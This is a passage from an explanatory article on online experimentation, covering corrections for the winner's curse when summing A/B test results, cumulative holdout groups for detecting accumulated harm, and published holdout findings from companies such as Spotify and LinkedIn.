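Kessler studied a part of Amazon's service that moved from nearly raw estimates to posterior means in 2024, comparing the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by more than 30%. True effects also varied more, which he interprets as a sign of more ambitious ideas. By the model's estimate, the value of testing rose by about 60%, even though the number of launches fell by more than half. In another part of Amazon that kept using raw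 estimates, the number of tests rose and their precision hardly changed.

These results fit the model but do not show that the scoring rule caused the change. Amazon introduced new launch criteria at the same time and began to block launches that did not meet them, which alone could explain much of the fall in launches. Something besides the fall in the number of tests, such as longer tests, must also have contributed to the gain in precision, because spreading the same users over 15% fewer tests would lower the standard error by only about 8%.

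*Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi, 2026) studies a similar conflict and proposes two remedies, shrinkage and sample splitting. With sample splitting, as in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, a company uses one part of the data to select features and another to measure them, so a team gains nothing from a lucky error in the first part. This gives the company fairer estimates of what it launched, but less power to detect harm before the launch, because each part has fewer users.

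## Can the total effect be estimated from the tests already run?

A company that tests every change can estimate the total effect by adding up the estimates from each launch. This sum can be wrong if the true effects do not add up to the total, or if the estimates are biased. True effects often do add up, even when features interfere with each other. Bias is the bigger problem, but a company can correct for much of it.

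### When separate effects add up

Let R₀ be the complaint rate of the product with none of the changes, R₁ the rate after the first launch, and so on up to R_N. Then

R_N − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_N − R_{N−1})

because every rate in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels out. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Each bracket is the difference between the product just after a launch and just before it. An A/B test compares exactly these two versions if the control group has the product as it then stands and the company launches the tested change as it is. The true effects in the tests then sum exactly to the total effect.

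This is true even if features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether users also have another. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* claims otherwise. In its example, feature A raises the share of users who click by 2%, and feature B changes the layout, which partly cancels this gain. The tests run at different times and neither detects the interaction. Together, the two features might bring a gain of 1.5% instead of 4%.

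If the company launched A before it tested B, these numbers cannot all be right. Both groups in B's test would already have A, so any reduction B caused in A's gain would lower B's measured effect. For the combined gain to be 1.5%, B's true effect in its test would have to be −0.5%, and adding the two effects would give the correct total. The company could not tell from the test that an interaction caused the loss, but it doesn't need to know the cause to get the total right.

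In the example, adding the test results overstates the total effect if the company tests both features before launching either and keeps the users of the two tests apart. Nobody then has both features, so each test shows a gain of 2% and the sum is 4%, while launching both gains only 1.5%. The sum is more accurate if the tests overlap. Suppose each test gives its feature to a random half of the same users. A gains 2% among users without B and loses 0.5% among users with it, so its test shows an average gain of 0.75%. B's test shows the same, and the sum is the correct 1.5%. But if each feature goes to only 10% of users, few people have both, and the sum is 3.5%.

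Spotify gives two more reasons why test results might not sum to the total effect. First, a change may gain 1% against last month's product but only 0.5% against this month's, because another launch has already produced some of the same gain. This causes an error only if the company waits between testing a change and launching it. Second, some launches improve one metric and worsen another, which other launches then improve. A company avoids this problem if it adds up the effects of every launch on every metric instead of counting only its wins.

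Interactions may also be small in practice. Eppo, which sells testing software, writes that unexpected interactions are "rare and tiny", citing evidence from Microsoft among others. It adds that they are rarely the reason the total effect is far from the sum of the separate effects.

Percentage increases compound, so adding them understates the total. Ten increases of 1% make 10.5%, which is close enough to 10% that Mudd and colleagues treat small relative effects as additive. The error becomes large over many launches in the same direction. In the running example, 88 launches each add 0.02 percentage points to a complaint rate that starts at 1.0%. If each increase were measured as a percentage of the complaint rate at the time, the increases would sum to about 102%, but the complaint rate would have risen by 176%.

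### What breaks the sum

Besides tests that run at the same time, several other problems can make the sum wrong, and running more tests does not reduce these errors. Effects can change after a test ends, for example because users get used to a new layout or because a harm takes months to appear. A company may test a feature in one country and then launch it worldwide, where users react differently. A team may also fix bugs and adjust settings after the test, so the launched version differs from the one it measured. Any change launched without a test is missing from the sum.

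The telescoping sum also covers only the launches the company made, in the order it made them. Chou and colleagues at Netflix instead ask how much the company would have gained under a different launch rule. A different rule would have changed the product that later features were tested against, so they have to assume that each feature's effect does not depend on other launches.

Even when the true effects add up exactly, the company has only estimates of them, and the winner's curse makes the estimates for launched features too favourable. Researchers have proposed three ways to correct the estimated total.

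### Subtracting the bias

In *Winner's Curse*, a paper from the travel site Airbnb, Lee and Shen (2018) estimate the bias of the total and subtract it. A feature passes with probability 1 − Φ(z), and by the bias formula, a launched feature's estimate is too high by s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) on average. The product of the two, s × φ(z), is the amount each test adds to the expected bias of the total, whether or not the feature passes.

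The value of z depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. To get around this, according to Mudd and colleagues, Lee and Shen use plug-in estimators, which replace the true value in the formula with a measured one. They calculate the margin of error with the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data.

A plug-in correction removes most of the bias for the online shop with 100 equally good features. The shop's launches seemed to have raised sales by 21%, but the real gain was 8.4%, so the bias was 12.6 points. Putting each test's own estimate into the formula gives an average correction of 11.2 points and a corrected total of 9.8%.

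The correction is less accurate in other cases, because the estimates it relies on are noisy. If none of the shop's features had any effect, the bias would be 2.9 points but the correction would average 5.4, so the launches would seem to have lowered sales. The calculation also needs a fixed launch threshold, which a company doesn't have if its managers sometimes overrule the test. It corrects only the total, so it cannot show which teams or features contributed most.

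### Shrinking the estimates

Shrinkage corrects each estimate before adding them up. Kessler uses the posterior mean of each launched feature, as in his proposal for rewarding teams, and adds these up:

corrected total = sum over launched features of [w × estimate + (1 − w) × μ], with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

As before, μ and τ are the average and standard deviation of the true effects of all tested features, and s is the test's standard error. The weight w is lower for noisier tests.

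The company has to estimate μ and τ from its own tests. The average of all the estimates gives μ. The estimates vary both because true effects differ and because of chance, so subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the estimates leaves τ². For the online shop, μ would be about 0.5% and τ about zero, because all its features have the same true effect. The shop would then count each of the 17 launched features as 0.5%, and the corrected total would be very close to the true 8.4%.

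Kessler proves that the corrected total is unbiased if true effects follow a bell curve with the assumed average and spread. The formula doesn't need to include the launch threshold. A shrunken estimate is already the best guess given the test result, and the company decided to launch based on that same result, so knowing that the feature launched adds no information.

This argument fails if the launch decision also depended on something the model leaves out. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, features had to pass on two metrics, but the analysis used only one. Ordinary shrinkage then became less accurate as the true effects on the two metrics became more closely related, and it pulled the estimates too far down.

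Kessler's corrected total for Amazon's 2023 launches is 41% of the raw sum, with a 95% interval from 39% to 43%. The correction varied a lot between product groups, leaving one with 58% of its raw total and another with only 20%. The second group's total was slightly higher than that of one other group before the correction, but only about half as large afterwards. A company that allocates budgets by raw sums could therefore reward the wrong teams.

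The interval is narrow partly because it treats μ and τ as known. To see what happens when they are wrong, Kessler ran simulations based on the standard errors of past Amazon tests. In some, extreme true effects were more common than in a bell curve, and in others, the company had the wrong value for τ. Shrinkage gave a less biased total than the raw sum unless the company believed that true effects varied less than half as much as they did. The simulations support the method, but they cannot confirm the figure of 41%, because nobody has measured the real total.

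Extreme effects are a weakness of ordinary shrinkage because it reduces all estimates of the same precision by the same proportion, including those of rare big successes. Mudd and colleagues designed a variant called Bayesian hybrid shrinkage to avoid this. They published a first version in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. In practice, they set μ to zero and replace τ² in the weight with

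v = (estimate² + τ²)/4

so that larger estimates keep more of their value. Suppose the standard error equals τ. Ordinary shrinkage toward zero halves every estimate. Hybrid shrinkage reduces an estimate of one standard error to 0.33, but an estimate of six standard errors only to 5.4.

Mudd and colleagues checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new users. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average gap between the original estimate and the repeat's result by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. Because the repeats contain chance errors too, the estimates probably moved closer to the truth by more than these percentages. But the comparison covers only individual experiments, and a method can reduce the typical error of single estimates while still leaving a small bias in one direction, which would add up in a total.

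The statistician Andrew Gelman also favours shrinkage over Airbnb's approach. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a reply to a reader who doubted that Airbnb's method was very effective, he recommends fitting a multilevel model but doesn't explain why. Such a model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates this distribution together with the effects. Kessler's formula is a simple case. A fuller model could give each product area its own average and spread, so that a team with unusually strong ideas would not be pulled toward the company average. Mudd and colleagues note that such models are more flexible but take more computing, which is a drawback for a platform with thousands of tests.

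### Splitting the users

Sample splitting, which selects features with one part of the data and measures them with another, avoids assumptions about how true effects are distributed. Chou and colleagues use a version called cross-validation, which makes use of all the data. For tests that compare one new version with the current one, it works as follows:

1. Randomly divide the users of each test into P equal groups, called folds.
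2. Set one fold aside and apply the launch rule to the users in the other folds.
3. If the rule launches the feature, record the effect measured in the fold set aside. Otherwise, record zero.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds in turn, and average the P results.
5. Add up these averages over all tests.

Cross-validation removes the winner's curse. However, it applies the launch rule to data from fewer users than the real test had, which may change the decision. It therefore estimates what the company would have gained if its tests had been smaller.

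In the online shop, a rule applied to half of the users would launch only about 11 features instead of 17. With two folds, the estimated total would be 5.3% on average, well below the true 8.4%. With ten folds, the rule is applied to 90% of the users and the estimate rises to 7.8%.

The shortfall is usually smaller when the launch rule is less strict. Chou and colleagues give a formula for the shortfall when true effects average zero and every feature with a positive estimate is launched. Under this formula, cross-validation underestimates the total by at most 29% with two folds and about 5% with ten. In their data from 123 Netflix tests, the estimates stayed stable as they added folds, which suggests that the remaining bias was small. According to the corrected figures, a new launch rule would have increased the total gain by about 33%. The evidence for this improvement was suggestive at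 best by the usual standard (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09), but Netflix adopted the rule.

*Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) shows that this bias is a general feature of sample splitting. A company can reduce it by using a larger share of users to decide on the launch, but the estimate usually becomes noisier because fewer users remain to measure the effect.

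They also found a shortcut for launch rules that depend only on a test's estimate and standard error. The company can simulate the two halves instead of dividing the users. It draws a random error with the same standard error as the test, then adds it to the estimate for one half and subtracts it for the other. For example, if a test showed a gain of 1.0% and the random error is 0.3%, the two halves show 1.3% and 0.7%. The company repeats this with many random errors. A company could therefore apply sample splitting to old tests even if it has deleted the data on individual users.

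Sample splitting can handle launch rules that use several metrics, as long as the company still has the users' data. The company applies the full rule to the data from some of the users and measures the metric of interest in the rest. But the rule has to be explicit enough for a computer to repeat it. If a review committee decided which features to launch, nobody can say what it would have decided with only part of the data.

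### Which correction suits a total?

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared many corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. They studied experiments in which a company picks the best of several versions, and distinguished three aims:

- predicting how well the chosen version will perform,
- estimating how well the truly best version would have performed, and
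- choosing the best version in the first place.

The best way to choose a version is to pick the one with the highest raw average, using all the data and no correction. The best way to predict its performance depends on which kind of error matters. In simulations based on data from the testing platform Optimizely, where 82% of versions had no effect, cross-fitting (the two-fold form of the method used at Netflix) had the least bias. Shrinkage had the smallest typical error, which combines bias and noise, and a new method by Berman and colleagues gave the most reliable confidence intervals. The raw estimate needed no correction when one version was clearly better than the others.

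Berman and colleagues' distinction also matters for totals over many launches, which they did not study, because a shared bias accumulates faster than chance errors. A correction that reduces noise by accepting a little bias can therefore work well for a single feature but poorly for the total. This favours sample splitting with many folds, or shrinkage with carefully estimated averages, when estimating the total.

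### Finding harm that no single test detects

Researchers developed these corrections mainly for success metrics, but companies can also use them to estimate hidden harm. In the running example, each feature's harm of 0.02 points is only 0.45 standard errors in a single test. Averaging all 100 estimates makes the standard error ten times smaller, or 0.00445 points, so the same harm is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. This leaves little doubt that the features are harmful on average. About 39 tests would be enough to detect the harm with 80% power.

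Similarly, if someone weighs the suitcase on the bathroom scale with and without a paperback, and repeats this a hundred times with similar books, the average difference will be close to the weight of one book.

The company could calculate this from the guardrail estimates of all its tests, without any new users. It would have to include the tests of features it dropped, because the estimates for the launched features alone add up to only about half of the true harm.

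Multiplying the average harm measured across all tests by the 88 launches gives a total of 1.77 points, with a margin of error of about 0.77. This works because all the features are equally harmful. Suppose instead that 20 features each add 0.10 points and the other 80 are harmless. The average harm is still 0.02 points, but the guardrail stops most of the harmful features, so the average is lower among those that launch. The same calculation would give 1.63 points, three times the true total.

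Shrinkage could handle both cases better, but only if the company chooses the right μ. Mudd and colleagues set it to zero, which means assuming that a feature has no effect unless there is evidence of one. That is cautious for a success metric, but on a guardrail metric it means assuming that features are harmless. If every feature does a little harm, no single test provides much evidence of it, so shrinkage pulls nearly all the estimates to zero and the estimated total leaves out almost all of the harm.

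With μ fixed at zero, the running example gives a τ of about 0.02 points and a weight of 0.17. Multiplying the raw sum, which was already too low, by this weight reduces the total from 0.90 to 0.15 points. Hybrid shrinkage toward zero would do little better, at about 0.2 points. If the company instead estimates μ from all its tests, the estimates shrink toward the shared harm, and the total is about 1.77 points. Estimating μ from the launched features alone would leave the total at 0.90.

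The table compares the methods in both cases. Each figure is the average result calculated from the formulas, in percentage points added to the complaint rate.

| Method | 100 features add 0.02 points each | 20 features add 0.10 points each, 80 are harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| True total of launched features | 1.77 | 0.55 |
| Raw sum of their estimates | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Average of all tests × number of launches | 1.77 | 1.63 |
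| Plug-in correction for bias | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| Shrinkage toward zero | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Shrinkage toward the average of all tests | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| Sample splitting with ten folds | 1.78 | 0.63 |

The plug-in correction and sample splitting come close to the true total in both cases. The plug-in correction does so partly by luck in the left column, because its errors happen to be small at this distance from the threshold. Shrinkage toward the average overestimates the total in the right column because a bell curve fits the features poorly when most are harmless and a few do a lot of harm. Sample splitting slightly overestimates harm, although it underestimated the shop's gains, because a guardrail test with fewer users lets more harmful features pass.

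An unbiased method can still be imprecise. With 100 tests of this size, the estimates of the total have a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points. In the left column, the company could tell that the launches did harm, but not whether they added one point or two and a half. In a service with 50 million users, that is the difference between about 500,000 and 1.3 million extra people with a serious complaint each month. In the right column, the company could not tell whether the total differed from zero.

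The estimates also require the company to measure the same guardrail metric in the same way in every test and to keep the results of abandoned features. Tests that a team stops early because the harm looks large can distort the average, since teams are more likely to stop a test when bad luck makes the harm look larger than it is.

No correction can recover a harm that the tests did not measure. If a feature doesn't cause complaints until three months after launch, a two-week test will miss them, and they can't be included in the total. To detect such a harm, the company would need a group of users who still have the old product.

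## How does a holdout group measure everything launched at once?

A cumulative holdout group is a random group of users who keep the old product while everyone else receives each new launch. An ordinary A/B test's control group lasts only until the test ends, but a holdout group serves as the control for every launch in a period. A company can therefore measure the launches' total effect with a single comparison instead of adding up separate estimates. Harms too small to detect in individual tests can add up to a difference large enough for this comparison to detect.

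Companies have different names for this method. Spotify calls it a cumulative holdback, Etsy refers to "persistent experiments" in *Understanding the collective impact of experiments*, and Microsoft refers to "holdout flights" in *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024). Long-running groups of this kind are common in online testing, according to *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026).

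### From the draw to the release

Before the first launch, the company decides how large the holdout group should be and draws it at random. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives a typical size of 1–5% of users. Etsy holds out 8% of its traffic, and *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes how LinkedIn kept 2% of its members out of a whole set of experiments. *Lesson 4* of Spotify's course on testing recommends planning the final comparison as an ordinary A/B test, calculating how many users that test would need, and making the holdout at least that large. Goetz-Weiss and Cai point out in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments* that a holdout usually can't measure launches made before it existed.

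During the holdout period, every team must keep its tests and launches away from the group, which testing software can enforce automatically. Spotify also warns teams not to exempt a change from the holdout because its effect seems small. This is especially important for measuring accumulated harm, which consists of effects that seemed small. Etsy reports that its teams often adopt changes with little or no measured effect, as long as they don't hurt the key success metrics. These changes add noise to Etsy's estimate of how much money its launches bring in, but they are the launches of most interest to a company looking for hidden harm.

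The company then compares the two groups' metrics in one of several ways. Spotify's glossary describes comparing the holdout with everyone else at regular intervals. Statsig compares the holdout with an equally large sample of the other users. Etsy and the search team in Spotify's *Search Journey Towards Better Experimentation Practices* wait until the end of the quarter and then run a final A/B test inside the holdout. Half of the holdout receives all of the quarter's changes at once, and the other half keeps the old product a little longer.

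Comparing the holdout with everyone else is better for finding hidden harm than running a final test inside the holdout, for two reasons. It uses the whole holdout as the control group instead of half. It also includes users who have had the earliest launches for months. The treatment half of a final test has had them for only a few weeks, so the test would miss a harm that takes three months to appear.

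Finally, the company gives the group all the changes and starts again with new users. On its quarterly schedule, Spotify draws the next group around day 50, because tests that start then may run into the next quarter. The final test runs from day 91 to day 121. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022) reports that most product teams on Facebook's main app drew a new group of 1–5% of users every six months.

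Drawing new users for the holdout spreads the burden of going without new features and also protects the measurement. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) warns that repeated adjustments can lead to overfitting on the holdout, meaning that a company adapts its product to the random quirks of one group of users. The holdout then no longer provides an independent check, even though it still appears to.

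### A third group without running tests

At any moment, many users outside the holdout group are in the treatment groups of running tests, and some have seen features that the company later dropped, so what they experience is not exactly the launched product. Suppose ten tests are running in the example, each giving half of these users a feature that adds 0.02 points to the complaint rate. Together, the tests add 0.1 points to the group's overall complaint rate, as much as five launches.

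Goetz-Weiss and Cai therefore describe a layout with three groups:

- The holdout, typically 1–5% of users, keeps the product as it was at the start.
- A second group of the same size takes part in no tests either, but receives each change once the company has decided to launch it.
- The remaining 90–98% take part in the tests and also receive the launches.

The difference between the first two groups measures only the total effect of the launches. GrowthBook, a vendor of testing software, considered this layout but decided against it, objecting that the comparison ignores what the failed tests did to most users and that putting another 5% of users in the clean group leaves fewer for ordinary tests. The loss for ordinary tests is modest. If the two groups together take 10% of users, the standard errors of the other tests grow by about 5%.

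Whether GrowthBook's first objection matters depends on what the company wants to know. Tests can harm users while they run, so comparing the holdout with everyone else gives a better picture of what users experienced. But it overstates the harm that will remain once the tests end. A company with enough users could make both comparisons with the same holdout.

### Holding back one feature

A long-term holdback withholds a single feature or policy for a long time from a random group of users, who still receive every other launch. In *Hold-Out Groups*, the marketing site CXL describes how Pinterest added a number badge to its notifications for 99% of users and withheld it from the other 1% to find out whether people would grow tired of it. Statsig reports that Facebook shows some users no advertisements so that it can measure how advertising affects their use of the service.

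A long-term holdback can show whether the effect of one feature lasts. *SQR* (2018) recommends a holdback only if the team has a clear question of this kind, because in its authors' experience most ended without anyone learning anything.

A long-term holdback reveals little about accumulated harm because its two groups differ by only one feature. In the running example, the company would have to withhold a feature from about 1.5 million users to have an 80% chance of detecting its harm of 0.02 points, and it would need a group that size for each of the 88 launches.

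### Why the signal grows with every launch

A cumulative holdout becomes more sensitive as harm accumulates. If N launches each add a harm of h, the difference between the groups is N × h. The standard error depends on the number of users, so it stays roughly the same however many launches there are. The number of standard errors by which the groups differ is therefore

holdout: N × h / s_H

where s_H is the standard error of the comparison. Pooling N separate tests gives the same total, but each test adds its own chance error, so the standard error is s√N, where s is the standard error of one test. The result is

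pooled tests: N × h / (s√N) = √N × h / s

In the running example, the holdout has 100,000 users and the other group has almost 50 million. Nearly all of the chance error therefore comes from the holdout, so s_H is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100,000), or 0.0315 percentage points. For a single A/B test, s is 0.0445 percentage points.

| Launches | Total harm, in points | Holdout: harm in standard errors | Same number of pooled tests: harm in standard errors |
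|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 88 | 1.76 | 56 | 4.2 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.5 standard errors. The holdout reaches that power after four launches, when the complaint rate has risen only from 1.0% to 1.08%. Pooled tests reach it after about 31 launches (the earlier figure of 39 was for a two-sided test). After 88 launches, the holdout measures the total harm to within about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the estimates from past tests.

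The other layouts need more launches because they compare smaller groups. With a comparison group of another 100,000 users, the company would need about six launches. If it instead split the holdout into two groups of 50,000 for a final test, it would need about eight.

Holdouts also have an advantage when good and bad effects mostly cancel. Suppose 100 launches each raise or lower the complaint rate by 0.02 points at random. The typical total change is 0.2 points, which is more than six standard errors for the holdout but less than half a standard error for the sum of the 100 test estimates. The holdout result also avoids the winner's curse, because the company did not use the holdout's data to choose the launches.

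Practitioners disagree about how large a company must be for a holdout to work. According to Eppo, holdouts rarely have enough power unless a company has millions of users. Martini (2023), in *Holdouts*, considers even a 1% holdout too small for any company without Facebook's scale. The size needed depends on the total effect. At a service with one million users, a 1% holdout would contain 10,000 people and would detect the harm in the running example after about 12 launches. If each launch did a quarter as much harm, detecting it would take about 50 launches.

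### Rare and severe failures

Serious complaints affect 1 user in 100 in the example, but the worst failures, such as a payment to the wrong person, are much rarer. Suppose one such failure affects 1 user in 100,000 each month, and the 88 launches together make it 2.8 times as common, the same proportional rise as for complaints. No ordinary test could detect a single launch's contribution, because that would take more than 3 billion users in each group. A holdout needs far fewer users because it only has to detect the combined rise.

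If the launches had no effect, the holdout would have the same failure rate as everyone else. The company therefore checks whether the holdout has too few failures for that to be plausible. For 80% power, the bell curve gives a required size of

M = (1.645√r + 0.84)² / ((r − 1)² × λ)

where

- M is the number of user-months in the holdout, one user-month being one user observed for one month,
- λ is the monthly failure rate of the old product, and
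- r is the factor by which the launches have multiplied this rate.

With r = 2.8, M is about 4/λ, so the holdout must be large enough to have about four expected failures. At a rate of one failure per 100,000 user-months, that requires 400,000 user-months, for example 100,000 users for four months. At one per 10 million, it requires 40 million user-months.

The bell curve is a rough approximation for such small counts, so the result should be checked with the Poisson distribution, which gives exact probabilities for rare and independent events. In 400,000 user-months, the old product produces four failures on average, while the new one would produce 11.2. With an average of 11.2, the probability of five or fewer failures is 3.3% and the probability of six or fewer is 7.1%, so five is the highest count that is significant at the 5% level. With a true average of four, the holdout will have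 five or fewer failures 78.5% of the time, so its power is just under 80%. Power moves up and down in small jumps because counts are whole numbers, but from about 423,000 user-months it stays above 80%. The same probabilities apply to a failure rate of 1 in 10 million with 100 times as many user-months.

The table shows how long a service with 50 million users would have to wait.

| Failure rate of the old product, per month | User-months needed | With 1% of users held out | With 5% of users held out |
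|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.8 months | 5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 million | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 million | 6.7 years | 16 months |

These times start only when all 88 features are in use. If the company counts failures while the features are still launching at a steady pace, the average rate among everyone else is only 1.9 times the old one, and the holdout needs three times as many user-months. Releasing the group every quarter makes detection harder still, because one quarter's launches would multiply the rate by only about 1.45. Detecting that increase takes ten times as many user-months as detecting the effect of all 88 features. Quarterly release gives holdout users new features sooner, but it can make the holdout useless for detecting rare failures.

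Smaller increases are also harder to detect. If the launches only doubled the failure rate, the holdout would need about 10/λ user-months instead of 4/λ. A holdout can also be too small for any result to be significant. With 100,000 users observed for one month, even zero failures would not be significant, because that would happen 6% of the time at the higher rate.

At 1 in 10 million, with 5% of users held out, nearly 140 more people would suffer the failure during the 16 months the company needs to detect the rise. For failures this rare and this serious, investigating each case would usually give an earlier warning than a statistical comparison. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a single incident hits thousands of users at once, the company learns little more about how often such incidents happen than it would from one case.

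### What a holdout costs

The most obvious drawback of a holdout is that some users go without improvements. If the launches gradually raise sales until they are 5% higher at the end of the period, a 2% holdout costs the company about 0.05% of its sales over that time. The effect on users may matter more, and Spotify considers withholding large improvements an ethical problem. Most teams respond by keeping the group small and limiting how long anyone stays in it. The objection is weaker when the company suspects that the launches do hidden harm, because users in the holdout would avoid it.

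A holdout group that is too large can be hard to shrink. Statsig recounts that Instagram chose the size of its advertising holdout when it showed few ads and needed to detect small effects. As the advertising business grew, the group became far too expensive. Shrinking it took months and risked spoiling the main measurement the company relied on.

Some changes must reach everyone, including the holdout group. A company can't leave a known security hole open for 2% of its users, and Spotify writes that most organisations exempt bug fixes, legal requirements and infrastructure changes from holdouts. If both groups receive a fix to the old product, the comparison stays fair, but it no longer includes the effect of that fix.

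A broad exemption for infrastructure is more worrying. Spotify says that teams generally don't need to hold back minor bug fixes and migrations to new systems, because these aren't meant to improve the product, but it also says that such technical changes often have only downside risk. If 20 of the 88 harmful launches in the example were exempt, the holdout's complaint rate would rise to 1.4%, and the measured harm would fall from 1.76 to 1.36 percentage points. Spotify says teams should hold back any technical change they expect users to notice and record what they could not hold back, but neither safeguard covers a slowdown that nobody expected.

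Engineers also have to keep the old product working. Each launch leaves a switch in the code that decides which version a user gets, and the team normally deletes it soon afterward. With a holdout, the switches accumulate until the holdout ends, and engineers have to test both versions. Martini notes that the company also has to maintain old documentation and train support staff to help users of both versions. If the product relies on a recommendation model, the company must also keep retraining the old version on current data. Otherwise the new version will look better just because it was trained on more recent data.

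If the old version breaks without anyone noticing, the comparison is worthless, so Statsig recommends checking on the holdout group about once a month. It also recommends a focused code cleanup when the holdout ends. Shorter holdouts keep this work manageable but are less sensitive to rare failures.

Holdouts work best for logged-in users, according to GrowthBook's *Holdout Experiments*, because the company has to recognise the same person for months. They are poorly suited to features that people use together, such as shared document editing. In such cases, Statsig suggests holding out entire organisations so that colleagues all have the same version.

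### Finding the launches that did the harm

A holdout can show that 88 launches together nearly tripled complaints, but it can't show which launches were responsible. Martini considers this inherent in the design and advises companies to look for flaws in their testing process rather than for a single harmful launch. That advice suits the running example, where no single launch is to blame. In practice, harm may be concentrated in a few launches or in one team's work, and a company can narrow down the source in three ways.

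One option is to stagger several holdouts. Suppose the company draws a group of 100,000 users at the start of each quarter and keeps all four groups until the end of the year. The January group has none of the year's launches, while the April group has those of the first quarter, so the difference between them is the effect of the first quarter's launches. The difference between the April and July groups is the effect of the second quarter's launches, and so on. The four differences add up exactly to the total effect, by the same telescoping sum as for single launches.

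With 22 launches a quarter, each difference would be about 0.44 points, or at least roughly seven standard errors. If a launch began to cause harm a few months later, the company could still trace the harm to the quarter of the launch, which it could not do just by watching the complaint rate rise. However, the company must keep up to five versions of the product running. GrowthBook recommends a simpler schedule with two overlapping groups. The company withholds the first half-year's launches from the first group, then keeps that group for another quarter to measure their effect. The second group is already in place during that quarter.

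Companies can also give each team its own holdout, whose users miss that team's launches but receive everyone else's. Spotify's search team does this every quarter, and Optimizely's *Local holdouts* describes a feature for holding users back from selected changes only. In the running example, a team with nine launches would add 0.18 points to the complaint rate, an increase that a holdout of 100,000 users could easily detect.

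Etsy has weighed separate holdout groups for each page against a single one for the whole company. A company-wide holdout measures the combined effect of all launches, but a change to a small part of the site barely affects its results. Page-level groups give clearer results that are harder to combine.

Team holdouts can also mislead when features from different teams contribute to the same harm. If a failure occurs only when a user has both feature A and feature B, removing either one prevents it, so each team's holdout shows the full harm and adding the two results counts it twice. If either feature alone is enough to cause the failure, removing just one changes nothing, so neither team's holdout shows any harm. Only a company-wide holdout, where users have neither feature, would reveal it.

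The most direct approach is to switch features off again for a random group of users. Microsoft calls this a reverse experiment, and Statsig calls it a backtest. The only preparation needed is keeping the switch in the code, so a company can use it even for features launched before its first holdout.

Switching features off one at a time works well if a few of them do most of the harm. It fails when many features each do a little, because each effect is too small to detect, as it was in the original tests. At a complaint rate of 2.8%, the company would have to remove a feature from about 4 million users to detect a harm of 0.02 percentage points with 80% power.

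It is more efficient to switch off half of the features for one group and the other half for another, then split the more harmful half again. If a single launch did all the harm, seven rounds would find it among 88. If the harm is evenly spread, both halves will look equally bad in every round. With 100,000 users in each group, the company could keep splitting until each set had about seven launches. Differences between smaller sets would be too small to distinguish from noise, so the company would have to decide about sets of features instead of single ones.

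Removing a feature for a backtest may annoy people who have come to rely on it, which makes the feature look better than it is. Removing it also disables any later features that depend on it. Statsig therefore recommends backtests mainly for technical changes that users can't see.

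## What have long-running holdouts found, and where have they misled?

Companies have published few results from cumulative holdout groups. Most published studies use a long-term holdback to test a single policy, such as showing ads. These studies show that short tests can miss or underestimate harm. The evidence that many small harms have added up unnoticed is weaker. Spotify makes the most direct claim but gives no figures.

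### What cumulative holdouts have found

Spotify writes in its glossary entry on holdout groups that its holdouts have revealed cases where experiments with positive results had a negative combined effect over several months. Spotify doesn't say how many cases there were, how large the effects were or which metrics got worse. The entry also promotes Spotify's testing software.

Spotify attributes such losses to interactions between features. In its example, a company launches three changes in a quarter, each after a positive test. The new introduction for first-time users creates expectations that the new recommendation algorithm doesn't meet, and the new settings page makes it harder to adjust the preferences the algorithm relies on.

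This explanation works if the tests ran at the same time on separate users. If each test instead included the earlier launches, the negative total must have another cause, such as effects that worsened after the tests ended. The winner's curse could also be responsible. Suppose a company tests 1,000 features that each reduce engagement by 0.2 standard errors. About 15 will show a significant improvement by chance. If the company launches those 15, their total effect will be negative even though each one had a positive test.

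Other companies have described their holdouts without publishing much about the results. GrowthBook reports that product teams at X, formerly Twitter, ran half-year holdouts followed by a quarter of measurement. Spotify's search team ran its first end-of-quarter test in June 2021, but the company's article covers only the method. Etsy reports that the combined effect of a quarter's changes generally differs from the sum of their separate effects.

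LinkedIn has published a case in which a holdout revealed a harm. In 2021, the company ran more than 100 experiments over several months to get members to visit more often, for example by encouraging them to post and expand their networks. A holdout of 2% of members received none of the changes. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* reports that between October 22 and November 7, the changes significantly increased the number of jobs and pages members viewed.

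However, LinkedIn's automatic check for unequal effects on men and women flagged the holdout comparison. The check measures the gap between the two groups' averages on a scale from 0, if the averages are equal, to 1, if only one group uses the feature. The changes had benefited men more than women and widened the gap.

The researchers then searched 15 characteristics of members, such as country and number of connections, for groups that had reacted differently. Among members who had not been active recently, the changes led men to visit more and women to visit less. Among active members, men and women reacted similarly. The average over all members had hidden the harm to less active women. The researchers caution that differences in behaviour or in society could be the cause, so the result does not show that the product was unfair.

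By January 2022, when all the changes had launched, the overall gains were larger and the effect on the gender gap had faded, though the estimates still pointed in the same direction. The researchers think later changes probably helped. The winner's curse may also explain part of the apparent recovery. The check flags only extreme results, and the first estimate of the gap came from the period that triggered the alert, so it was probably too high.

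The paper does not trace the harm to particular experiments. It could have come from many small effects or from one or two larger ones.

### Google's ad experiments and lost cookies

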